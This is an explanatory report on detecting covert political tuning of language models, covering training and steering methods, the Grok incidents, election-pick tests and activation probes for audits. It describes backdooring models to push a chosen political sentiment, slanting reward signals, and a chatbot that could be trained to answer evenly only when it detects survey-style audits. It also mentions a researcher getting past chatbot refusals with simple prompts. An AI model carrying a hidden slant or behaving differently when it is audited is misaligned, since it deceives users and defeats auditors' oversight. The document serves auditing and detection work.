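# Detecting covert political tuning of language models by inspecting their internals

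## What covert ideological tuning is

Covert ideological tuning is an undisclosed change that a developer or owner makes to a language model in order to move its answers toward a political position. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are built on language models. Companies often adjust their models for tone, safety or accuracy, and most of these adjustments have nothing to do with politics.

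*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar threat in computer security: the company that builds a model may tamper with it to sway public sentiment for ideological reasons, with its users as the targets. Research on tampered models usually treats the builder as the victim of an outside attacker, who has to slip a few bad examples into the training data. A builder can slant as much of that data as it likes. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of models trained to express a chosen sentiment whenever a prompt touched a chosen topic. The tampering worked and left general performance largely intact, though hostile slants took hold more easily than favourable ones.

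This report's running example is a company that secretly tunes its chatbot to disparage one party's tax policy before releasing it. The chatbot still answers questions about football or computer code as it did before the tuning.

### What falls outside the definition

Many models lean politically although nobody intended them to. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found that most tests placed most of them left of centre. Rozado cautioned that this is not evidence that companies instil political preferences on purpose, since the instructions to human raters, or prevailing cultural norms, could produce the same pattern.

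Training data could also explain a political lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the open training sets of three model families and found that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and about 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88). A correlation across so few issues does not prove that the data caused the lean, but it makes an innocent explanation plausible, so even a marked lean is weak evidence of tuning.

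A political choice that the developer declares is not covert either, even if readers dispute it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual model and reports that its developers filter Russian state propaganda out of the training data, giving their reasons. Compliance with a published legal rule is also not covert. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators noticed answers close to the Chinese government's preferences and pointed to China's regulatory control over the model. Any further slant that the developer chose to add and did not disclose would be covert.

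Users can also ask for a slant, in which case they know where it came from. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) added the labels "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to descriptions of characters that models had to play, then measured how far the models' test answers moved.

Covert ideological tuning is different from "covert political bias", a term Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* for slanted wording and uneven helpfulness that a reader would struggle to notice in any single answer. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam. Such bias may be accidental, whereas covert ideological tuning is something a developer does and hides.

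### How a tilt sits inside a model

A model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. When a user asks the example chatbot about the tax plan, the program turns the question into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, which combine them with the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one question to the next.

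At each layer, the activation for one word is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose a researcher records the activations *h* while the model reads hostile descriptions of tax plans, does the same for friendly descriptions, and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = mean(*h* | hostile) − mean(*h* | friendly)

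The vector *v* is a direction, a vector in activation space that represents a concept or tendency, in this case hostility toward a tax plan. The dot product *h · v* gives a rough measure of how strongly a new activation *h* points in that direction. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations, gives a more precise measure.

A feature is also a direction, but an algorithm finds it without anyone naming the concept first. The algorithm approximates each activation as a sum of directions *d* from a large dictionary, *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, and keeps nearly all the amounts *a* at zero for any one input. In the example chatbot, one feature might respond to the party's name and another to contemptuous language. After the tuning, both might become active on a neutral question about tax.

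The company would most likely use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It would write questions about the tax plan, pair each with a disparaging answer, and adjust the model's weights until such answers become likely. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, fine-tuning replaces it with *W* + Δ*W*.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this tuning less expensive by training far fewer numbers. It leaves *W* unchanged and builds the change from two thin tables, Δ*W* = *BA*. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16 (the width of the thin tables), *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes researchers using low-cost methods of this kind to give two open models, Llama and Mistral, particular political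 viewpoints. The two thin tables form an adapter, which the company can merge into the weights or keep in a separate file. An auditor who received the weights without that file would be inspecting the model without its political tuning.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. If the company kept one checkpoint from before training on the tax data and one from after, subtracting the first from the second would give Δ*W* exactly. This is the simplest form of model diffing, which means comparing two models to find what differs.

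### Where an owner can tilt a system

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, much of it from the web. An owner can bias the model by choosing that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

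Waight and colleagues believe that state media has so far influenced commercial models indirectly and unintentionally, but they worry that states may come to exploit this influence. A political tilt from pretraining does leave a trace in the weights, but there may never have been a clean earlier version for an auditor to compare them with, because the base model (from which the developer makes the finished chatbot) already has the tilt.

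Fine-tuning also marks the weights, and here a "before" copy normally does exist, at least on the developer's own machines.

A slant trained in through the reward signal is harder to spot from the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Phan and colleagues used this method to reduce slant. Their judge, itself a language model, placed answers on a scale from left to right and gave the highest reward at the midpoint. With about 500 prompts for balanced wording and about 500 for equal helpfulness, they raised the wording score of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent. An owner could presumably train a slant the same way by giving the highest reward to answers on one side of the midpoint. The weights would change, but the training prompts might look neutral, and the evidence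 of the slant would be in the judge's instructions.

Other methods don't change the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. The company could write there that the tax plan is reckless. xAI has acknowledged that a change outside the weights, to the software behind Grok's responses, steered the chatbot toward a political topic.

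Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The simplest form adds a direction *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation *h* at some layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted models' political answers in several languages without fine-tuning, by altering the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Steering ordinarily leaves the stored weights unchanged, but a developer can write a constant shift into the model as an extra term, which would show up in a comparison of files.

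The owner of a chatbot that searches the web also chooses which sources it can find. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models state media articles about territorial disputes and found that their answers shifted toward the claims of the country that produced the articles. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. In the tax example, the company could rank hostile newspapers first without changing the model.

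Inspecting only the weights would miss a political tilt that comes from a system prompt, ordinary steering or the search index. All three alter activations on the running system, so an auditor who can record those activations has a chance of detecting the tilt.

### How little data it takes

Early demonstrations needed little money and, by the standards of model training, little text. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) set out to push an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family to the right. He hand-curated 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, and used a second model to rephrase the questions and enlarge the set. Computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, consistently gave right-of-centre answers on tests not used in training.

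In his 2024 work, Rozado tuned one model to the left and another to the right, using larger datasets. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 text snippets (7.6 million tokens, the word fragments that models process) and a new RightWingGPT on 31,848 (6.8 million tokens). The text came from partisan magazines, books by political writers and machine-written answers. Each model moved to its intended side of the political spectrum.

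These results and the models are now old, and the training material was openly political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) obtained a broader effect from far less conspicuous data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned right or left. The models then shifted in the same direction on subjects absent from the training, including criminal justice and the environment. A set of 62 practical business and finance questions produced roughly three quarters of the shift. Scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a routine check of ability would not have revealed the change.

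Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting. Putting five of the training examples in a system prompt reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning on economics, but right-leaning examples had only a weak effect on other subjects. A company that wants to shift a model's answers on a single policy may therefore not need to fine-tune it.

The size of the effect varied with the model, the measure and the rest of the training data. In a LoRA replication on Google's open Gemma-3 12B, the average rightward shift on the judge's scale was 0.04, compared with 0.19 in the original experiment, and the leftward shift was 0.09, compared with 0.17. On an outside benchmark of survey questions, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 moved only a few hundredths of a point. Small datasets can tilt a model, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data removed about half of the leftward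 shift and most of the rightward one.

### What is at stake

The best direct evidence on whether a hidden political slant changes people's views comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Over eight weeks, the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the single open conversation.

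*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models explicitly instructed to argue a side had a large and statistically significant effect on people's views, while the models' ordinary informational answers had no measurable effect.

So there is little evidence that a covertly tuned chatbot could transform public opinion within weeks. The experiment still leaves some room for concern, because its chatbot opposed whatever each participant already believed. A company whose chatbot disparaged one party's tax plan would push every user in the same direction, possibly for years, and a one-point shift can decide a close election. Users also have an interest in knowing who shaped the answers they rely on, whether or not those answers persuade them.

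### What an audit must answer

An audit of the example chatbot would have to answer four questions, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others open.

1. Has somebody changed the model? An earlier checkpoint gives the clearest answer, where one exists and the auditor can get it.
2. Toward what? All fine-tuning alters weights, mostly for dull reasons, so a difference between two files does not reveal a political direction. Intentions are a poor guide as well: when Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately balanced economics answers, it still ended up to the right of where it began.
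3. On purpose? Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 50 answers about workplace policy, in the style of a human resources consultant. It moved left by about 90 per cent as much as the model they had trained on left-leaning economics, with nearly the same pattern across subjects. The same internal change could thus come from a political operative or from a careless personnel department, and telling them apart takes evidence from outside the model, such as training records or internal messages.
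4. Is the changed model the one people use? A company could give auditors a clean checkpoint and serve the public a different one, or serve the same weights behind a hidden system prompt.

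## Evidence from questioning deployed chatbots

Most public evidence of political tilt comes from asking chatbots questions and reading the answers. In this black-box testing, the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs and needs no help from the developer. Ordinary users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered the best-known case by accident.

### The Grok episodes of 2025

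Grok replies to users publicly on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, its replies kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how this happened to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI then said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy.

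The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that answer to the May change too, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. xAI promised closer monitoring and tighter controls on staff. IT-Online reported that xAI would also publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review each change.

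In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions on 8 July.

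xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model. Musk's own explanation was different. In a post of 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts may be partly right. Nobody outside the company could check either of them by talking to Grok.

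Outsiders noticed these failures because they were so crude. A bias confined to one party's tax policy would not appear in an answer about baseball. The July episode also showed that publishing a prompt helps only if the published text contains everything the model receives.

A slower change is harder to interpret. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that their answers generally had not shifted in response to Washington politics, with Grok the one noticeable exception. Quiz scores cannot show whether a shift came from a deliberate political decision or was a side effect of some other update.

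### Forcing a choice in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, a much larger test found that the models behind two chatbots favored opposite sides. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. It questioned the models through their APIs, the interfaces software developers use to send requests to a model. The researchers demanded a single name for each race, without hedging, and let the models search the web.

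Grok picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers about midterm races, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races.

Those percentages exclude refusals. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, re-examined Convovo's published data, in which each model was asked the same question three times for each of 479 races. The counts below are derived from those data.

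| Answer, with web search on | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

As a share of all answers, GPT still named a Democrat 75 per cent of the time and Grok a Republican 66 per cent of the time. Each model favoured the same party even in districts where that party was unlikely to win. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

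Parikh later turned off web search for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose the Republican in one and declined to choose in the other five. Grok declined in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's decision is mostly "in the weights", whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

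The conclusion about GPT is plausible, although hidden instructions on OpenAI's servers could produce the same result. The conclusion about Grok is weaker because Grok writes its own search terms, and a political tilt in the weights could appear first in those terms. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that they favoured immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. Refusals don't establish neutrality either, and three answers are too few to reveal a lean. Another problem, which 林 points out, is that the larger follow-up switched off search and supplied names and parties at the same time. In that version, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43.

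The sources that Grok found did lean right. A conservative Christian voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. But Grok drew heavily on the New York Times in *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), which traced the searches five models ran when given voters' questions about the Senate races. The sources a model finds may depend on how the question is worded, so one set of citations is weak evidence of how an owner has set up the search.

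Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They may just be directions for using the search tool, but an outside tester cannot rule out a political instruction among them.

OpenAI objected that the test had used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions," its spokesperson said. Grok's maker, by then called SpaceXAI, did not respond to TechCrunch in time. The consumer apps of both companies refused to answer Convovo's question, which supports OpenAI's objection. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers that ChatGPT gave to people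 seeking voting advice.

Parikh replied that he had since got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and that the recommendations largely matched his earlier results. He also argued that the same lean could matter in less direct conversations, such as when someone asks which election issues are most important, but Convovo did not measure those. Its result is good evidence that the models behind the apps lean when forced to choose, though it is weak evidence about what most voters read.

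### The Washington Post's test

Four months earlier, a test with a different design had placed Grok on the left. Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to six models through their APIs for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul marked every answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

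OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. For example, it favoured abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the most even-handed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

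The scoring seems sound. Schaul asked each question five times and had a second model classify the answers. Its classifications matched Schaul's own in 98 per cent of cases, and the balance between left and right stayed fairly stable.

Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that its chatbot Claude normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit does favour one-sided answers, because two positions take more words than one, but Gemini's answers included both.

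Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, fell furthest short of its maker's stated aim. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The two tests' results for Grok may be consistent. The tests may have covered different versions, and they set different tasks. Schaul asked for a short opinion on a policy, while Convovo asked for a candidate's name after a web search. But anyone who saw only one of the tests would have gotten the wrong general picture of "Grok's politics".

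### Why questionnaire scores are unstable

One problem with questioning chatbots is that their answers depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the popular online quiz Political Compass, 25 items from a Pew Research Center typology, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans.

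For the survey questions, they compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans by means of the Wasserstein distance. For a question with *k* ordered options, this is

*W* = (1 / (*k* − 1)) × Σ |*F*(*i*) − *G*(*i*)|, summed from *i* = 1 to *k* − 1,

where *F*(*i*) is the share of the model's answers at option *i* or below and *G*(*i*) is the same share for a party's supporters. Identical answers give 0. If the model always picks the first option and the party's supporters always pick the last, *W* is 1.

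With no information about the questioner, all six models leaned left. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most. When Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence in which the questioner identified as a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 points, to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the questioner was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent. Measured by distance, the average rightward shift was about eight times the leftward one.

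Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models respond to an unidentified questioner as if that person wants a left-leaning answer. When asked which option the questioner hoped to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time for an unidentified questioner, 87 per cent for the declared progressive and 19 per cent for the declared conservative. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher barely changed the answers, as one would expect if the models were already responding as if to a researcher.

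Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative (r = 0.80), and they treat this as a sign of accommodation. This is weaker support, because there are only six models and each model's starting score is also used to calculate its shift. A model that starts near the left end of a scale also has more room to move right. The baseline lean is real on these questions, as Törnberg and Schimmel accept, but a single score does not describe how a model will answer everyone.

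When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 per cent of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. A developer who wanted to hide a chatbot's political slant from auditors could train it to give balanced answers whenever a question looks like part of a survey.

The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the questioner gives no identity. In a pre-registered experiment, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) asked ten models about ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part they changed only the contested terms, so that a question about "undocumented migrants" became one about "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side the model took in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models (whose weights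 anyone can download) and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones.

Changing the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. Building a political assumption into the question moved them by 1.14 points, but that result is harder to interpret because the two versions made different claims and a model may simply have agreed with each. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tried 2,700 invented user biographies. The user's stated ideology influenced answers far more than race, gender, age or education did.

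The ranking of models can also change with the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order, depending on the language and on whether the scale was economic or social. Some of these swaps were between models with nearly equal scores. The general pattern held when the questionnaire was translated afresh, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording or the choice of test.

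The language of a question does not always affect a model's political answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues, who put 239 statements from voting-advice tools to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. Those six models had already passed a robustness test, so they may have been more consistent than most. A tester who wants to call one model more left-wing than another should at least check that the ranking holds in a second language and with a second questionnaire.

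### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A narrower comparison is more useful for detecting tuning. If a tester gives the same prompt *x* to a fine-tuned model and to the base model behind it, and scores both answers as *s*, then

*d*(*x*) = *s*(tuned, *x*) − *s*(base, *x*)

measures how far the later training moved the answer. The tester no longer has to decide what a neutral answer would be, and any lean already present in the base drops out. The result still depends on the prompt and its language, so the tester needs a range of both.

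In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) applied this design to Russian disinformation about Ukraine. They started with Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and three models fine-tuned from it. Lapa is oriented toward Ukrainian language and culture, and Saiga toward Russian. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT developed the third, MamayLM, for use in Ukraine. They gave all four models the same prompts in Ukrainian, Russian and English, with no system prompt and no randomness in word choice.

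The prompts covered ten disputed narratives, including the status of Crimea and the denial of atrocities at Bucha. In one format, a model had to divide 100 per cent between two opposing positions: that Ukraine has deep roots of its own as a nation, and that its separate identity is an artificial creation.

Kamińska and Klynina found that a Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance to Russian narratives when they asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected the disinformation most strongly. They attribute this to the composition of the training texts, the languages covered and the prompt format, which mattered more than the community a model was meant to serve.

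Four models and ten narratives are too few to establish a general rule about fine-tuning, but this is another case in which the makers' aims poorly predicted the result. The comparison was easy because anyone can download Gemma. For a closed chatbot, outsiders have to rely on older public versions or saved answers.

### Measuring slant across pairs of answers

All these tests look for a position that a model openly takes. A tuned chatbot could avoid taking one and still put more caveats and warnings on one side's arguments. Phan and colleagues designed their consistency measures to catch this by comparing answers to matched requests. Their test set pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue both for and against each subject.

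A judge model then reads the two answers in a pair together. It looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing in seven categories, including selective emphasis and blaming a whole group on one side but only a few extremists on the other. It rates the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias, and the average rating over all pairs is the Sentiment Consistency score. A second score, Helpfulness Consistency, averages the judge's ratings of how helpful each answer is on its own.

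Both scores are needed because a model can easily look fair on one alone. A model that hedges everything will seem balanced but unhelpful, while one that argues enthusiastically for whatever the user requests will be helpful but use sharply different wording for the two sides. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent for sentiment and 76.3 for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 and 87.6, the best of the commercial models, but the later Grok 4.3 scored only 25.2 and 71.5.

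An auditor would want to investigate Grok's drop from one version to the next, but the scores don't show which side a model favours. A sentiment score of 25 per cent means the judge found a lot of uneven wording, which could favour either side or alternate between them. The helpfulness score is an average over individual answers, so a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right gets the same 50 per cent as one that half-helps everybody. An auditor looking for covert tuning would do better to subtract one side's average score from the other's on each topic.

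Choosing the pairs also takes political judgement. Obama and Reagan have different records, and a fair writer would not criticise them in identical terms. Phan and colleagues found that other leading models, acting as judges, ranked the tested models in the same order. A quirk of one judge therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the judges could share a bias. Running the same pairs on an earlier version of the model would help here too, since any unfairness in the pairs would affect both versions.

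### Which audit questions outside testing can answer

Outside testing is best at showing which way a chatbot leans. If the example chatbot disparages one party's tax plan and treats the rival plan better, across many wordings, languages and types of user, the tilt is real whatever its cause. Testers may still miss a narrow tilt, because they have to think of asking about tax. Researchers can estimate how much automated questioning misses by trying it on planted models, whose hidden behaviour they chose themselves.

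Determining whether somebody changed the model is harder and requires a record of its earlier answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues logged the exact model identifier with every request, because a model's behaviour can change while its public name stays the same. A sudden shift in the answers between two dates is good evidence that something in the system changed, but a new system prompt or a different search index could cause it as easily as new weights.

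A chatbot's answers alone provide almost no evidence of the purpose behind them. The Grok posts of May 2025 would have read the same whether the instruction came from a rogue employee or from the company's leadership.

Outside testers who question the public app can be more confident that they are testing the model people use than someone inspecting files from the developer can be. The inspector needs separate checks to confirm that the app runs the weights in those files. Convovo's results through the API show how much it matters that outside testers use the app itself.

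The source of a political tilt is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Testers can switch search off, as Parikh did, and on some APIs they can write their own system prompt. But they cannot remove the company's hidden instructions, and a tilt that survives every such test could still come from those instructions or from steering. Identifying the source requires access to the model's weights or activations.

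## Reading political lean from one model's activations

An auditor who can record a chatbot's activations can check for political lean without waiting for a biased answer. Language models represent American party politics internally, and a simple classifier can read that representation with high accuracy. Detecting covert tuning this way is harder, because harmless changes also shift activations.

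### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for party politics, a researcher collects texts by politicians of both parties and labels each one Republican or Democratic. The researcher then runs every text through the model and records the activation *h* at one layer, usually at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. The probe computes

score = *w · h* + *b*,

where *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts the score into a probability,

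*p*(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), and training had produced *w* = (0.5, 0.3) and *b* = −0.2. The score would be 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, which gives a 62 per cent probability that the author is a Republican.

Training a probe does not change the language model. The probe's weights *w* form a direction, and the dot product *w · h* is the projection of the text's activations *h* onto it.

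The probe then needs a test on new texts from new speakers. If the same senator's tweets appear in both training and test data, the probe can score well by picking up that senator's home state or favourite slogans. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican text scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

### The partisan direction in Llama 3.1

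Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. Probes at the first few layers did little better than chance, but the AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 under five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a direction with an AUC of only 0.715.

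When Tam asked the model for each author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain more partisan information than the answers do. The gap between the probe's AUC and the model's accuracy somewhat exaggerates this difference, because only the probe had learned from labelled tweets and because ambiguous tweets lower AUC less than they lower accuracy.

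Tam does not report splitting the data by speaker, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising individual members of Congress. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that a political probe on the same model reached 90 per cent accuracy using the output of a single attention head.

Tam then changed the model's activations at layer 18 while it completed 150 prompts. The model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. When pushed right, it also attributed a quotation to a real Republican congressman that Tam could not trace. Its answers to some prompts with no obvious political content changed too. When asked where in the United States to move, it suggested Austin and Portland after a leftward push and Oklahoma City and Omaha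 after a rightward one. Its advice on buying a car did not show a similar difference.

These results show that the direction affects what the model writes but doesn't predictably control the opinions it expresses. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it. Removing the partisan component produced a plain description of Bernie Sanders, but also the claim that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care". An auditor therefore can't treat a projection of zero as political neutrality. Tam gives examples of the effects but no success rate across the 150 prompts.

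### Measuring how a concept affects a decision

Steering can also measure whether an internal concept influences a particular judgement. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, applied this idea to gender and race. They first removed any explicit mention of, say, gender from the input. They then replaced the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*.

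Here *v* is the direction for gender, *u* is the same direction scaled to length one, and *ρ* is how far *h* already lies along it, measured from a neutral average. Subtracting *ρu* removes the existing gender signal, and adding *λv* puts a chosen amount back. Cyberey and colleagues varied *λ* from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, recorded the decision each time and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measures how much the model's decision depends on gender.

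One task was to judge 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Changing the stated gender in the text moved Llama 3.1 8B's predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. Steering gave a slope of 5.1 points per unit of *λ*, with men rated as worse risks.

Steering might have created this bias instead of revealing it, so Cyberey and colleagues ran another input-output test, replacing the stated gender with first names. Names that belong almost exclusively to one sex produced a gap of 4.3 points, close to the steering result, so the first input-output test had evidently missed a real bias. But the gap fell to 1.3 points when the set also included names with up to a tenth of their bearers from the other sex, so the large effect appears only with very strong gender cues.

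The size of the slope also depends on how the researcher obtains the direction. In decisions about convicting a defendant, Saul-7B, a model for legal text, had a sensitivity to race of 19.7 points with one direction and 4.6 points with a direction from a different dataset. The sign was the same, but an auditor shouldn't rely much on the exact number.

Cyberey and colleagues' method would carry over to the tax example, though they did not test it on politics. The auditor would describe the tax plan without naming its party, ask the chatbot to rate it out of 100, and steer the chatbot's activations from one party to the other. If the rating changed much more steeply than in a reference model, the plan's perceived party would be influencing the chatbot's judgement more than it should.

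### Turning a probe into an audit

In a simpler audit without steering, the auditor trains a political probe on a reference model, gives the reference and the suspect the same neutral prompts, and checks whether the suspect's activations lie further along the political direction than the reference's.

Both models must come from the same base, because the individual numbers in unrelated models' activations don't correspond to each other. A checkpoint from before the tuning would be the best reference, if the company kept one.

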